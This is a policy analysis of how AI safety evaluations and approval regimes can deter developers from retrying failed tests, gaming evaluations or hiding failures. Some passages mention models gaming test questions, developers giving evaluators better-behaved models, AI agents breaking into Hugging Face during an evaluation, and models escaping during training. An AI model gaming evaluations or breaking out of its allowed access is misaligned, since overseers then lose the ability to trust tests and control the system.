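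Penalties also work only if the developer can pay them. A start-up with $5 million can't pay a $50 million penalty, so the regulator might ask for a deposit before the test, which some honest start-ups couldn't afford.

Fees can pay for evaluators. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, notes that company fees supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. It suggests a similar arrangement for AI but warns about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. An agency that collects a fee for every attempt to pass also has less reason to discourage pointless attempts.

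A waiting period after each failure takes away selling time instead of money. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the system could earn $2 million a day for 500 days and each evaluation takes 30 days. If developers must wait 90 days after each failure, the unsafe developer gives up after four attempts instead of 13, and the value of the right to keep trying falls from about $206 million to $73 million. However, the developer of a safe system that fails by bad luck loses $180 million in sales during the wait. The regulator could waive the wait for developers that prove they have made a repair, but a safe system has nothing to repair, so its developer would need a quick appeal instead.

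### Registering candidates and disclosing failures

A regulator can't charge for attempts it doesn't know about. A register would require developers to list each version before testing it and to report the result, good or bad.

Medical research offers some evidence that declaring a trial's main outcome in advance reduces selective reporting. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began registering such trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. The most likely explanation is that researchers who had declared a main outcome could no longer pick a flattering one afterwards, though medicine changed in other ways over the same period.

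AI developers test their models constantly, so most entries in a register of every test would be uninformative. But if the register covers only formal tests, developers will do more of their testing informally, on questions very similar to the official ones. A reasonable compromise is to register each version before it is tested on the evaluator's questions and keep logs of all other testing for inspectors.

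The regulator can safely publish the number of attempts, but publishing the details of a failure is riskier because an account of how a model helped someone design a weapon could help others do the same.

### Fresh and undisclosed questions

Using newly generated test cases prevents developers from training on the questions in advance. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, such cases blocked harmful updates that a fixed benchmark sometimes allowed.

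New test questions can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 200 flaws would cost $10 million to $20 million, and the developer might learn all of them the first time the evaluator used them.

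Keeping the choice of tests secret is cheaper. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer run an agreed set of tests and the regulator repeat a sample, without revealing in advance which ones. Suppose a developer reports 100 tests and fakes five of the results. If the regulator repeats 20 at random, it has a 68% chance of picking at least one of the fakes. If the developer knew which 20 would be repeated, it could fake only results from the other 80.

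Repeating the tests catches false reports but not gaming, because a model that has learned to refuse one style of question will refuse it again. The regulator also needs its own secret questions to catch gaming. These are hard to keep secret because evaluators often test a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can record everything they ask. The evaluator would need either an enforceable promise that the developer won't record the questions or a copy of the model on its own machines.

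### Proof that the developer fixed the cause

The FDA requires a resubmission to address every deficiency. This rule seems to favour fixing problems over getting lucky on another try, since refused drugs were most likely to be approved later when the company could fix what was wrong.

An AI developer often can't tell why its model failed, so proof of repair would have to rely more on further tests. *Certified Safe* would require a developer that retrains its model after missing a requirement to repeat a large, representative sample of its earlier tests, because retraining could break something else. The developer could instead ask to release the same model under tighter limits, for example to fewer kinds of user. This resembles a bank cutting its planned payout, and it does reduce the danger if the developer keeps to the limits.

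A rule like this encourages developers to give the narrowest plausible explanation of a failure. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique Amazon had reported, but that was little evidence of whether it would block other techniques. The evaluator should therefore try several related attacks, without telling the developer about all of them beforehand.

### One record for related systems

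A cap of three attempts still allows thirty-six if it applies separately to each of Orrin's twelve saved versions. By default, suspension orders under the FRONTIER Act also cover models derived from the suspended one. A resubmission rule could similarly count attempts across a model family, and it could also count them across all evaluators.

If evaluation records followed a model family, a bad record would give a developer reason to start a new family, even if the old model was better understood and easier to repair. A developer with a good record might be tempted to present a very different model as the latest member of the same family, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Failures should therefore carry over to later versions until the developer shows it has fixed them, but passes shouldn't carry over automatically.

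The evidence for family rules is thin. They seem necessary mainly because the other limits are so easy to avoid without them.

### Random retests after release

Surprise retests are among the best-supported remedies. They exposed the cheating classes in Chicago, and repeat readings were one of the changes that together made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

Medical devices that use AI show why checks should continue after release. A study described in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* found that 60 of 950 authorised devices had 182 recall events between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so early retests may be the most useful. Waiting for complaints isn't enough because, as *AEGIS* points out, nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy to the FDA.

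Suppose a system that passed by luck has a 10% chance each month of a surprise retest, which it would fail 95% of the time. The developer can then expect to sell it for about 256 days instead of 500. This reduces the value of a first attempt at the original evaluation from $40 million to about $16 million, so applying is still profitable. Retests at this frequency would have to be combined with a fine to deter the developer from applying.

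Retests could also remove safe systems from the market. With the same schedule, a safe system that fails 10% of its tests would have about a 15% chance of failing at least one retest over the 500 days. The regulator could require a second, independent failure before acting, which would reduce the risk to under 2% and still catch about 90% of the unsafe systems it retested.

The obvious way for a developer to cheat is to recognise the evaluator and give it a better-behaved model than customers get. A regulator can make this harder by buying access under ordinary customers' names.

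### Liability for later harm

Liability can deter a developer from releasing a system with a danger that no evaluation looked for. Depp, in *Certified Uncertain*, cites a 2026 study of medical devices by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo. It found that manufacturers introduced fewer new products while they were defending product-liability lawsuits, and that other companies in the same product categories also introduced somewhat fewer. But the drop was temporary, and the lawsuits led companies to develop safer devices. This is fairly direct evidence that liability encourages companies to fix safety problems but slows releases.

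Requiring AI systems to pass a safety evaluation before deployment can weaken liability, because companies that pass may argue that the government has judged their product safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court barred injury claims challenging the design and labelling of a device that had gone through the FDA's full premarket approval. Depp argues that Congress shouldn't make passing a federal evaluation an automatic defence. He also opposes strict liability for AI, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful.

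*Certified Safe* raises the opposite problem, that ordinary negligence law gives a company little reason to go beyond industry practice, because courts are unlikely to hold it liable for doing what its competitors do. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage internal testing, since a worrying result that the company ignored would help anyone who sues it.

### Penalties and concealment

Nearly every remedy here raises the cost of failing a test, which gives developers more reason to hide a failure. If hiding one saves a developer a $50 million penalty and the regulator discovers one hidden failure in five, the fine for hiding must exceed $250 million to deter it. If hiding the failure also saves a launch worth $1 billion, the fine must exceed $5 billion. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which *Certified Safe* recommends, could make smaller fines sufficient by raising the chance of discovery.

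Penalising only failures at the official evaluation would also help. A developer that finds a danger in its own tests, reports it and fixes it should face no penalty, or it will learn not to look, like the pilots who avoid doctors. But it could still skip these tests, so the regulator would have to require a minimum amount of internal testing.

### Approving updates in advance

If every change requires a new evaluation, a developer that finds a flaw in its safeguards may have to leave it unfixed until an evaluator is available. Makers of AI medical devices have a similar problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission for later changes, an approach that suits traditional hardware better than AI.

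In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the FDA what changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency proposed these plans in 2019, Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, and the current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan doesn't permit new uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*).

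*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers never used the same patient's data for both training and testing, and they checked that the update was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients. Holding every update to the original targets also stops small losses from adding up over successive updates.

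Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The public records of 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the methods, the likely effects and how the manufacturer would notify users.

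Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that unidentified barriers remain. Timing may partly explain it, since the FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 and issued final guidance only in December 2024. The numbers don't measure whether devices with plans got safety fixes sooner, which matters most for AI regulation.

The EU AI Act makes a similar exception for changes that a provider defined during the first assessment of a high-risk system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. Developers will want a broad one, such as "improvements to safety and performance", which would cover almost anything Orrin might do to its assistant. A definition such as "retraining the filter on newly reported attacks, with no increase in dangerous answers on these tests" would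 cover much less.

A plan also can't cover an attack nobody has thought of. For urgent fixes, *Certified Safe* would have developers notify the regulator, which could then run a sample of tests while the model stayed on the market. This seems sensible for a change that only adds safeguards. The regulator would still have to check for other changes, because a developer could include them in the same update.

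### Contesting a secret result

A developer that fails a secret test may have no way to show that the test was wrong. This matters because a test can have many flaws. OpenAI found serious flaws in more than half of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, and it could find them because the problems were public.

Publishing the questions after each evaluation would allow developers to challenge them, but the evaluator would then need new ones, and new questions about software flaws could cost millions of dollars. A cheaper option is to show the disputed questions and answers to an independent reviewer with a security clearance. The developer would learn what kind of danger the evaluator found, which it needs to know to fix the problem, but not the exact wording of the questions. Appeals take experts' time, though, and a developer with plenty of lawyers might appeal every failure.

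### Are there enough evaluators?

Most of these remedies require more testing, and in 2026 evaluators were already struggling. Some told Axios in July that developers were giving them days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several evaluators often had to share one connection to the model with a limit on requests, so they ran out before finishing a large test. These accounts come from testers who want better access, and Axios doesn't say how many had this problem.

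Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, linked these problems to evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill. Developers give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. A law could change that by making access mandatory. The Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update.

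The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed that access alone wouldn't be enough. Depp notes that the outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 in donated computing credits and reviewed around 1,300 long transcripts. They relied heavily on sometimes unreliable AI agents for the review and could reach only preliminary conclusions. The effort required for this one incident suggests that fully evaluating every update would be far beyond current capacity.

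A government evaluator would have trouble hiring as well. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, while the FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 experts. According to the paper, an AI regulator would probably need fewer, because few companies can afford to train the largest models.

### When a review runs late

Some proposals let developers release a system if the evaluator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one that would require an evaluation by CAISI before release but wouldn't let CAISI block the release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

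Under a stricter gate, a default right to release when reviews run late can undo much of what the other remedies achieve. Suppose the unsafe developer's system has a 5% chance of passing a completed review, but 20% of reviews run late. Its chance of release is then 24%, which raises the value of a single attempt from $40 million to $230 million and the penalty needed to deter it from about $42 million to $303 million. Developers might also try to delay reviews by submitting systems when evaluators are busiest or by answering evaluators' questions slowly.

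*Certified Safe* describes how a 1938 American law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. When the maker of thalidomide applied in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the law. An AI rule that sets a deadline for evaluators could similarly pause it while a developer owes them information.

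Even a deadline without automatic release can lead to worse decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

An evaluator with no deadline has little reason to hurry. People will blame it for a disaster after a false pass, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost to a delay. A compromise would be to let a developer whose evaluation is late release the system to a limited number of users, with close monitoring, until the evaluator finishes. That would reduce both the harm from a false pass and the reward for causing a delay.

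### The dispute over approval regulation

People also disagree more broadly about whether developers should need anyone's approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, consider approval regulation, under which a company can sell a product only after a regulator has judged experiments on it. They argue that companies have reason to test more when the regulator's standard is higher than their own. But they think simply copying the FDA's approach would suit advanced AI badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They recommend learning from other kinds of regulation and improving the tests.

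*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and proposes approval in stages, modelled mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model, and this would depend on the developer's security and its forecast of the model's capabilities. The regulator would compare the forecast with tests during training, and could pause training if the model became much more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the developer and regulator would agree on the requirements for release and the tests to show that the model met them. After approval, the regulator would continue to inspect the developer and could withdraw permission.

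The developer has some incentive to forecast a model's abilities accurately, because an underestimate could lead to a pause and a high estimate would require more expensive security from the start. How well this works depends on whether anyone can predict those abilities. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that this is often difficult, and that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or reliably prove that a model meets them.

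*Certified Safe* cites the very low number of deaths on American commercial flights since 2010 as evidence that approval can work. That figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in a type of aircraft the FAA had certified. The paper also notes that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Eleven months would still be a very long time in AI, where a developer may release several models in a year.

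The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that letting the government decide when a model is safe enough would lead to regulatory capture and political favouritism. Officials could punish companies they disliked, which is especially worrying for a product that people use to express themselves. Cato sees the suspension of Fable 5 as licensing in disguise, since the public never learned what standard the model had failed or what would have satisfied the government.

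The episode is good evidence that the standard was unclear. It's weaker evidence of retaliation, because officials could point to a reported flaw, even if they exaggerated it. Cato considers this informal vetting worse in some ways than a formal process like the FDA's, which has to give reasons and allow appeals. Cato opposes an FDA for AI, but its complaint partly supports a law with published criteria, and it calls on Congress to pass one limited to significant risks.

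Depp also argues that an approval rule may reduce competition and protect the large developers it is supposed to restrain, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions of dollars in revenue and a start-up can't. *Certified Safe* accepts that this could happen and suggests subsidizing small companies with fees from large ones.

Depp would have developers build safety into design and monitoring, as drug manufacturers do with quality, rather than seek approval. He acknowledges that the FDA's manufacturing rules are legally enforceable, which weakens the comparison. A careless AI developer has much less reason than a careful one to adopt such methods voluntarily.

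Other critics object that a test at release comes too late. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that testers can't yet reliably predict from a finished model's behaviour how it will behave once released, and that a sufficiently capable model could escape or cause harm while developers are still training or testing it. He accepts that product-safety rules may be useful alongside other measures.

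The second reason looked more speculative in 2023 than it does now. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argued that release was no longer the important barrier because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing. The staged approvals in *Certified Safe* partly address this because they begin before training, but they would give the regulator power over research as well as sales. If Cato is right about how officials use discretion, officials would then have many more opportunities to abuse it.
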